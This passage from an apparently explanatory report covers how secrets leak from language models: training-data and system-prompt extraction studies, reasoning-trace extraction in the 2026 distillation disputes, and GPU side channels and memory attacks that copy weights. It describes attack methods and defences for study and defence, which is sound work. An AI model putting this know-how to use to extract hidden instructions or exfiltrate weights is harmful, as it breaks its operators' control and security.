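With a strict rule for matches, these tests give a lower bound on how much text can be extracted. The total is hard to estimate, even for a model whose training data is public. Nasr and colleagues compared two tests on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. One test gave the model the words that preceded each passage in its training data, and the model completed 5,010 of the sampled passages correctly. The other prompted the model with short random snippets from Wikipedia, as an outsider without the training data would have to, and generated several hundred billion tokens. It found only 1,799 of those 5,010 passages but also found 618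 that the first test had missed.

Extrapolating from a small sample didn't help much either. A statistical estimate based on one billion tokens of output predicted that GPT-Neo 6B would reveal at least 3.6 million distinct 50-token sequences. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text, they found over 30 million. A test that finds no confidential text therefore shows only that one method failed at the scale tried.

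These tests are also worse at detecting trade secrets than novels, because an outsider confirms a match by finding the same words elsewhere. If a model reproduced an internal memo that had never been online, the comparison would count it as ordinary output, and only someone with the memo could recognise it.

### Recovering hidden instructions

System prompts are easier to look for because they are present in every request. For *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated agent that questions a model in different ways and learns which approaches work on it. They report that it succeeded on all 41 commercial models they tested, and that a single request was enough for 33 of them.

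The 100% success rate counts any extraction in which the model gave similar descriptions of its instructions across repeated and differently worded requests, because the researchers usually had no real prompt to compare with. They graded only 2% of the results as verbatim and 29% as detailed paraphrases. Another 68% were vague descriptions of a helpful, harmless assistant, which a model could give from its training alone. Consistent answers can also be false. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one.

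The evidence is stronger where someone could check the agent's answers. Its version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the text that xAI, Grok's developer, had published. The scores for two open-source coding assistants, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, were 0.87 and 0.67. Two independently written prompts for similar assistants would also resemble each other, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that the agent recovered 67% of the words.

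Zheng and colleagues then wrote prompts of their own and measured how well instructions to keep them secret worked on four models:

| Protection in the prompt | Average similarity of the recovered text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.719 |
| "Do not reveal" instruction | 0.676 |
| List of known attacks and how to respond | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced the score by 6.0%, but on Claude Opus 4.5 the score rose slightly. The longer instructions reduced the score by 18.4%, but they described the same kinds of attack that the agent used, so a new kind of attack might work better against them.

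Instructing a model "do not reveal this" only makes disclosure less likely, because the secret is already part of the input from which the model calculates every next word. An access control, such as a database permission, decides whether a program may read something before the program receives it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents are all tokens in one sequence, and that current models have no mechanism that enforces a boundary between them. If a model refused 99% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

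### Cleaning the training data

Models memorise repeated passages more readily, so developers remove duplicates before training. This makes the repeated passages less likely to leak, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of passages that leak. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of the open Pythia model, each trained with and without duplicates. In a billion tokens of output, the larger model reproduced 1.31 million distinct training sequences when trained without duplicates and 1.28 million when trained with them. Passages that appear in only one training document can also leak. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of them from GPT-2.

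Removing the secrets themselves is more reliable where a developer can find them. Zhao and colleagues report that rare or unusually formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is especially likely to be memorised. Software can search for such formats, but it will miss a malformed phone number or a confidential plan written in ordinary prose. Nasr and colleagues searched ChatGPT's output for personal details using fixed patterns, and also used a language model, partly to catch malformed entries.

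### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training record, so the developer doesn't have to know which ones are sensitive. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. When both are 0, the record has no effect. At ε = 2 it can make a result about 7.4 times as likely, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times. To enforce the limit, developers usually cap how far each record can move the parameters in a training step and add random noise to the combined change.

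Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. If a model trained without a certain record had a one-in-a-billion chance of printing a customer's account number in reply to some prompt, including the record could raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with passages from its training data. The privacy protection reduced the model's accuracy, and Google says it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

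A record in VaultGemma's guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the same secret appears in five sequences, the effective ε rises from 2 to 10, so removing duplicates still matters. The guarantee covers only training, so it does not protect the system prompt or documents that an application adds later.

### Output filters

A provider can check each answer for protected text before sending it. Google does this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ahmed and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both sometimes received an empty answer from the model with a notice about recitation. Ahmed and colleagues still extracted most of a book from it by changing their settings and wording. They also had to keep answers short to avoid the filters on several models. A filter that checks each answer separately can miss a book extracted in hundreds of pieces. To catch this, the filter would have to track the whole conversation.

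Filters that look for exact copies also miss passages with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how likely Llama 2 models are to produce such passages. In one example, the measured probability of the exact text was zero, but the probability of a version within five edits was 86%. Looser matching catches more of these versions but also blocks more legitimate quotations. It helps less with system prompts, which models mostly paraphrase, and users can evade it by asking for the answer in another language.

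### Separating tenants and keeping credentials out

Using a model doesn't change its weights, so one customer's conversation can't normally reach another customer through them unless the provider later trains on it. The risk comes from what the application puts into the context. Suppose an accounting firm keeps all its clients' files in one searchable store and tells the model to discuss only the current client's. If a search returns another client's invoice, the invoice is already in the model's context, and the user won't see it only if the model follows that instruction. The application should instead check the user's access rights before it searches, and should also keep each customer's conversation history and fine-tuned models separate. Even when each context contains only text the user is allowed to see, response times can reveal text in a shared cache, and the size and timing of encrypted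 traffic can reveal the text it carries.

Separation also limits the damage from hostile documents. Zhou and colleagues describe attackers who control a web page, email or file that the model reads and use it to extract the rest of the context. Such an attack can expose only what the application has put in the same context.

The same reasoning applies to passwords and access keys. A model that issues refunds doesn't need the key to the payment system. It can output a request to refund an order, and a separate program can check that the user is entitled to the refund, attach the key and send the payment. No prompt can then make the model print the key, because the model never received it. An attacker might still trick the model into requesting the wrong refund, so the program's check has to be strict.

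## Case reports of copying a model by training on its answers

A provider has to show customers its model's answers, even if it hides the model's probabilities, its system prompt and other customers' data. A competitor can collect those answers and train its own model on them. During 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three US government agencies accused other organisations of doing this. They gave counts of accounts and requests, but much less evidence of how much this had improved any rival model.

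### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from training data produced by a teacher model. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* notes that researchers introduced distillation to compress a large model into a small one that needs less computation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies still routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions.

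The copyist writes prompts that cover the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It can discard bad answers, for example by running the code the teacher generated and keeping only the programs that work. The student then predicts the teacher's answer to each prompt, one token at a time. If the student gives probability q to the token the teacher generated, the training program calculates a loss of −ln q and changes the student's parameters slightly to reduce it. For example, if the teacher's token is "Paris" and the student gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

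The teacher draws its tokens at random according to its own probabilities. Over many answers, the student's average loss for a given position approaches

−Σᵢ pᵢ · ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. This sum is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, so training pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities even if the interface shows only text. Log-probabilities would let the copyist do this with fewer answers, but it can manage without them.

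The procedure changes only the student's parameters and never uses the teacher's, and the two models may differ in number of layers and hidden dimension. Even two models with the same architecture can give identical answers with different parameters, as the proofs about the final layer showed, so a close match in behaviour does not establish what the original weights are. The copy is also limited to the range of the prompts. In a White House memo of April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups of distilling American models but said that the copies did not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

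A copyist can also use the teacher for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. The teacher can invent the tasks or grade the attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes copyists who ask the teacher to explain its grading in full. These explanations give them much more information than a score, including which errors the teacher checks for and how it weighs them.

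### What a reasoning trace adds

A student model trained only on the answer "408" to 17 × 24 has to find a method itself. A reasoning trace gives it the steps to imitate: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Raw traces also contain abandoned approaches and corrections. The security company Xint considers these traces much richer training data than final answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Many providers show customers only a summary of the trace for this reason.

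Researchers have not settled how much of a copy's improvement comes from the traces. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 ICML paper, cites conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning more when each is used alone.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November 2026, describes an internal experiment in which a teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked on coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model. One copy received what a customer can see (the final answers, the reasoning summaries and the teacher's use of tools), while the other had access to the exact traces. Both then went through light reinforcement learning. The scores below, in per cent, come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*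 (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and other software, and SEC-bench Pro is a second test of cyber skills.

| Test | Stage | Student with summaries | Student with exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
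| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

These results used the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. With about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning reversed, and the student with summaries scored 18.0% against the other student's 13.6%. Perhaps the other student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyber skills. The experiment supports this for a copyist with enough compute for long reasoning, at least with the one student model and training procedure tested. But the student that never saw a trace still reached 73% of the other's final score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised its score by 29 points, while having the exact traces raised the final score by 8. A copyist can also train a separate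 model to expand a summary into a plausible full trace, so a detailed summary reveals some of what the provider meant to hide.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House of Representatives committee accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees and "obfuscated methods" for getting around its defences.

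The same month, Google reported that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The prompts were meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google attributed attacks of this kind to private companies and researchers around the world, according to Rambler's Russian account of the report, *Что такое дистилляция и почему ее боятся ИИ-гиганты*.

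Anthropic followed on 23 February with accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It described resellers that spread customers' requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account as soon as it was banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

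The three firms wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek's prompts asked it to grade answers against a rubric. They also asked it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produced reasoning traces without extracting the hidden ones. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis and tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's own traces. MiniMax was still collecting coding data when Anthropic noticed. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it.

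Anthropic's next report, in September, covered seven Chinese laboratories. The largest operation came from people Anthropic linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept its responses as training data. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information, and the customers may not have known that Claude was answering them.

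*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but was not sure that all the operators belonged to one group, Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

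The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that distillation is the core of their development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. It also says the firms used resellers known as "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

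| Source of the figure | Accused | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Google's report | Unnamed | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| The Straits Times, on Anthropic's report | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 |
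| Tom's Hardware, on OpenAI's post | People linked to Moonshot, and possibly others | 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Six firms together | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges |

### The replies, and whether distillation is theft

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February report when TechInformed covered it. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. About two months later, OpenAI described the July campaign. After the September advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

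China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September that the U.S. accusations had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) gives a translation of the reply.

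The charge of a double standard has some support. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to OpenAI's account in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions that the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models. It also mentions the argument that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles.

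These comparisons don't settle the dispute, because the accusations combine two kinds of conduct. One is opening accounts under false identities to get around a ban, which would be deceptive whatever the customer did with the answers. The other is training a competing model on answers the customer paid for. In the second case, nobody takes a file and the provider still has its model, so "theft" fits less well than it does for stolen weights. The provider's clearest claim is that the customer broke its terms of service. OpenAI expanded its terms of service on 20 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, customers may not use its models or their output to generate, grade or select training data for a substitute model, and may not try to extract protected reasoning, even on someone else's behalf.

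### How far the evidence goes

The accusers had reasons to make the problem look serious. Anthropic used its February report to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and OpenAI has backed legislation that would let the US government impose sanctions on foreign distillers. These interests don't make the reports false, but outsiders cannot check the logs behind them.

The evidence is strongest on who sent the requests. Anthropic relied on internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Some industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services. If these details are accurate, ordinary customer activity would not easily explain them, though a reseller that mixes several clients' traffic could still inflate the number of requests attributed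 to any one client.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a model learned. An exchange can be a one-word reply or a long program, and the count includes answers that the copyist later discarded. The copyist's staff may also use Claude for ordinary work. The advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software. The number of accounts is also a poor measure because use per account varies widely. Anthropic's figures imply roughly 670 exchanges per account in the February cases and 43,000 in the Alibaba case.

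Measuring the effect would take an experiment like OpenAI's, comparing a student trained on the disputed answers with one trained without them. Only the accused firms could run that test on their own models. OpenAI's experiment shows that exact traces can improve a student, but not that any particular Chinese model improved this way.

The advisory's dates also cannot all be right. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). None of these could have contributed to the original R1 or V3, and the last four came out after mid-2025.

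DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant those, or may have merged observations from different periods. Even then, the stated end date is too early for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek could still have trained on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list and were available before either model was finished. The MiniMax entry has a similar error. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

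Moonshot could have used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as claimed, but it would have had little time. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 in June 2026, and by July Moonshot was denying that K3 came from distillation. A few weeks could be enough for a last round of fine-tuning, but not for training a large model from scratch.

### Detecting accounts and sharing intelligence

A single distillation prompt can look like an ordinary customer request. Anthropic's example asks for a data analysis with complete reasoning. The company became suspicious when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The advisory recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

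OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose markedly over the summer of 2026, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both. Bans raise the cost of copying, but a reseller can replace the accounts. Stricter identity checks are an example of a general trade-off that Toner (2026) described in testimony to the US Senate, between preventing misuse and giving customers easy access.

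Sharing information helps providers detect a copyist that spreads its requests across several of them, since each might see too little on its own to notice. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to exchange information on distillation. Sharing information does not work against a firm that buys conversation logs from legitimate users, because the provider sees only normal customers asking normal questions.

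### Protecting the reasoning trace

Hiding a reasoning trace from the screen was not enough to keep it secret. OpenAI's interface sends the hidden reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. The operators of the July campaign copied blocks from one conversation into another and got a model to write out their contents. They did not need to break the encryption, because OpenAI's own service decrypted the blocks for the model to read.

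Independent researchers had found a related weakness in systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early July, they fed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The providers then blocked this attack. In August, Xint found another way to expose the reasoning, through the feature that compresses long conversations. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October.

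GPT-6.2, released in November, applies a broader rule that ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read this reasoning. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse extraction attempts and uses classifiers to check requests and outputs, including the values a model passes to outside tools, which could otherwise leak reasoning.

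OpenAI tested these changes with six attacking models that had only the information available to an outside user and adapted their approach to the responses. Their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. At these rates, the number of earlier traces recovered by 16,000 independent attacks would fall from 8,640 to 32, probably too few to be useful for training.

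Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two tests, so the figures do not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI chose the attacking models and ran the evaluation itself. A person who finds a new attack path, as Xint did, could do much better than the average automated attack.

Honest developers are also affected, because their software often shortens old messages or replaces them with summaries, which now makes the service discard later reasoning. The model may then have to work the problem out again, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to the history without rewriting it, or using its own compression feature.

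O'Shei (2026), a developer, objects to hiding reasoning traces at all in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. He argues that customers pay for this text and need it to see when an automated process is going wrong, before it does something destructive. His objection has some force because the measured benefit of secrecy is limited. A summary can help with debugging, but it may omit the step where the error began.

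Anthropic announced similar protections in October 2026. It says the protections cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its own platform by a factor of 10 to more than 100 and wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks. OpenAI's November post gives no corresponding error rate.

### Altering answers for suspected copyists

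The advisory recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. A provider could give vaguer explanations or leave out steps while keeping the final answer correct. It could also introduce errors, but a copyist who checks answers automatically would discard many of them. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the accused firms already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copyist might also detect them by sending the same prompt from a suspected account and an ordinary one and comparing the responses. A fair test of this defence should therefore train the student model on filtered data.

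Wrongly suspecting a customer is more dangerous when the provider responds with subtly worse answers than when it bans the account. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal, but one who receives a worse answer may put faulty code into a product or act on an incomplete analysis. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to copyists, and that its detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It will flag 95 copyists and 999 honest customers, so more than 90% of the affected accounts will belong to honest customers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make its answers less useful for distillation without harming legitimate customers, but its February report gives no results for them.

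For this reason, a provider should openly refuse or slow down suspicious requests before it considers altering the answers. It should alter answers only when it has strong evidence about the account, and it should leave facts, calculations and code intact.

### Proving copying afterwards

A watermark adds a statistical pattern to a model's answers while leaving them useful. For each token, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. A student model trained on enough of this text can pick up the same preference. To test a suspected copy, the provider generates text from it and counts the favoured tokens. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 500 should be favoured, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 560 would be nearly four standard deviations above that, which would happen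 by chance less than once in 10,000 tests if the tokens were independent.

A fingerprint is a more specific mark. The provider gives an unusual but harmless response to certain rare prompts and later checks whether the suspected model gives the same response. If the provider uses different responses for different groups of accounts, it might also learn which group supplied the training data.

Neither method stops the student from learning, and a copyist can weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the answers. A positive result can also have an innocent explanation, because people publish chatbot answers online and a developer may collect them without contacting the provider. A model calling itself Claude is even weaker evidence, since models can easily pick up the wrong name from public text. Fingerprints that the provider gave only to suspected accounts would be more convincing.

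Anthropic's February report relies on account and network records and doesn't mention testing the accused firms' models for a watermark. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1 and V3, so outside researchers could check them for one if an American provider had watermarked its answers beforehand. The researchers would need the secret key to the watermark. Someone copying the model could use that key to remove the watermark from future data, so the provider would probably have to entrust the test to an independent examiner.

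## Laboratory experiments on timing, power and memory traffic

The attacks in the last three sections all used answers that the provider had sent. But running a model also takes time, moves data through memory and draws power, in ways that depend on the model. Information that escapes this way is called a side channel. In the experiments below, researchers used side channels, and sometimes direct reads of memory, to recover anything from the length of an answer to a complete set of weights. What they recovered depended mostly on what access they had to the machine.

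### Why a computation reveals its structure

To multiply a vector by a matrix, an accelerator has to read the whole matrix from memory. The amount of data is

bytes = rows × columns × bytes per number

Suppose an observer sees 1,158,266,880 bytes move for the final matrix of gpt-oss-120b and knows that each number takes two bytes. The matrix then has 579,133,440 entries. Many shapes fit that total, but if the hidden dimension is a multiple of 64 between 1,000 and 10,000, only 19 values divide it exactly. If the observer also knows that the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, the hidden dimension must be 2,880.

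Timing gives the same information less precisely. An accelerator that reads one terabyte per second takes 1.158 milliseconds to read this matrix. A measurement accurate to 1% would put the hidden dimension between about 2,851 and 2,909, and the only multiple of 64 in that range is 2,880. The measurement is harder on a real server because the accelerator overlaps its steps and processes many requests together.

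Power consumption can reveal the numbers in the matrix, which sizes and times don't. Changing a bit in a register, a small store inside the processor, takes a little energy. Suppose a register starts at zero and then receives an unknown weight multiplied by a known input. For inputs of 1, 3 and 5, a weight of 3 gives 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four ones in binary. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three. If the third input takes the most energy, the weight is more likely to be 3. Thousands of other operations run at the same time, so an attacker has to compare the predictions for each possible weight with a very large number of power recordings.

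### A neighbour on another GPU

Giving each customer a separate GPU doesn't isolate them completely. GPUs in the same server exchange data with its main memory, often through the same memory controller, and heavy traffic from one GPU can delay another. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues used this delay to observe a language model. Their program ran on a second GPU without special privileges and only timed reads of its own memory.

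The delay depended more on how many different memory pages the victim wrote to than on the total amount of data. The researchers traced this to the hardware that translates the GPU's memory addresses, which has to look up each new page in main memory. The signal disappeared when they switched the translation off and returned when they switched it back on.

Researchers tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO Blackwell cards. Their estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths when they fixed each length in advance, and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model could stop by itself. These figures cover only runs in which their program could detect where one answer ended and the next began. It did so in six of nine runs on the three larger models, and failed when requests overlapped or came less than about a second apart.

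The same signal sometimes showed whether the model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. Balanced accuracy, which would be 50% with random guessing, reached 95.5% on the smallest model. The method failed on Mistral-7B, which answered prohibited questions at full length.

The attack also needed a server that kept part of the model in main memory and steadily moved data back and forth. Against an unmodified production system, vLLM with LMCache, it did no better than chance. Song and colleagues did not try to recover architecture or weights, and an attacker who knows the length of an answer learns more about the customer's request than about the model.

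They also showed that two cooperating programs could use the delays to send data between GPUs at 20 bits per second. This covert channel requires a program inside the victim's service to send the data. In earlier work, *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) sent more than 25,000 bits per second between partitions of a single GPU that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature is supposed to isolate from each other.

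Even at that rate, sending the 60.8 GiB file of gpt-oss-120b would take about 240 days. At 20 bits per second, it would take over 800 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only 13 seconds. Someone who already had the encrypted weights from storage could then use the key to decrypt them.

### Reading a neighbour's memory

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found a way for one program to read another's weights directly. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can drain charge from the next row and flip a bit there, an effect known as Rowhammer.

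Page tables determine which parts of a GPU's memory each program can reach, and NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in that same memory. The researchers flipped a bit in the attacking program's own page table so that one entry pointed to another page table. The program could then change its own permissions and read or alter anything in the GPU's memory.

The researchers tested this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. The victim ran open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families. Copying about 16 GB of weights took a minute and a half. Calculating the average, spread and share of zeros in each layer and comparing them with those of published models took another 15 minutes.

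All 11 models matched the right family, though the reference statistics came from four of them. Similarity to the correct family ranged from 0.97 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. The margin was sometimes small, as the Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2. The statistics couldn't distinguish Llama 2 from its chat version, and they would not identify a secret model that resembles no published one.

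The attacker would have the weights themselves, which is more than the name of the model's family. Lin and colleagues left rebuilding a working model from the copied memory to future work. They also used the compromised GPU to take full control of the host computer, which makes the attack relevant to a server with only one customer, where a single hijacked program would be enough.

The main limit is the hardware. The researchers turned off error-correcting memory, though they found two cloud companies that offered such cards with it off by default. They produced real bit flips on only one card. Nobody had shown the effect on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in the data-centre accelerators that usually serve the largest models. NVIDIA said in a security notice that several generations of its GPUs, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected. The attacker also has to share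 the victim's GPU, but Jain and colleagues say that large language models typically run on dedicated servers.

### Electromagnetic measurement beside the machine

Changing currents in a chip also produce radio waves. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) measured these waves from two kinds of GPU while the GPUs were using their Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in current models.

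The first target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices, whose exposed silicon lets a probe sit directly above it. It ran an image network with two layers. The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, usually with between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings, where earlier work needed millions. For one weight, combining three signals from the same recording reduced the number to just over 10,000.

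The experimenters could choose the network's inputs and set three of every four to zero, so that each result depended on a single weight. An attacker can't do this with a language model because its token vectors are fixed.

The second target was an RTX 4090, a gaming card, running Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers placed an antenna 100 cm away, behind glass, and made two million recordings. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group, and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. They did this once in each of three matrices. The true value ranked first in the first matrix, fifth in the second and twelfth in the third.

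Without the seven known weights, the attacker might have to consider up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for each of the model's more than one billion weights. Horvath and colleagues write that exploiting the distant signal is not yet practical, but the antenna clearly showed how many tokens the model was generating.

The attack would be more useful against a company that has adapted an open model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of additional weights. The attacker could download the open model and would have to measure only the added weights. But the researchers did not recover a LoRA adapter or test a data-centre accelerator, which would have many similar chips running near it.

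### Recording the internal bus

The PCIe bus carries the weights themselves, so someone recording its traffic doesn't have to infer them from faint signals. *Hermes Attack* (2020) reconstructed whole neural networks from the bus traffic of three NVIDIA GPU platforms, and the copies were as accurate as the originals. Jain and colleagues point out that the method relies on the predictable order and layout of the weights.

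If a model fits in the accelerators' memory, a recorder attached after the service starts will miss its weights. But a server that keeps part of the model in main memory constantly sends weights across the bus. Song and colleagues measured about 58 GB per second on one such server. Trusted hardware can encrypt this link, so a passive recorder would capture only unreadable data.

Jain and colleagues also describe an attack called TunnelS, in which another host uses a modified driver to read GPU memory while the bus is idle. Zhang and colleagues' paper has a similar name, but its covert channel needs a cooperating sender and does not copy a victim's memory. The evidence for copying therefore comes from Jain and colleagues' own test, in which they report that an attacker could extract 48 GB in about 45 seconds.

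The experiments used L40S cards, which are data-centre GPUs but use ordinary graphics memory rather than HBM. The attacker started with the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair. The attacker sorted the copied memory into continuous blocks and tried different orders until the reassembled model gave the right output. With standard serving software, this recovered up to 11 GB of weights, or 16 layers of a Llama model, in about eight hours.

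### Signals that expose users' text

Some side channels reveal information about customers' text but almost nothing about the model. The best-known example is network packet size. Many services send each token as soon as the model generates it, and encryption hides the token's letters but normally not its length.

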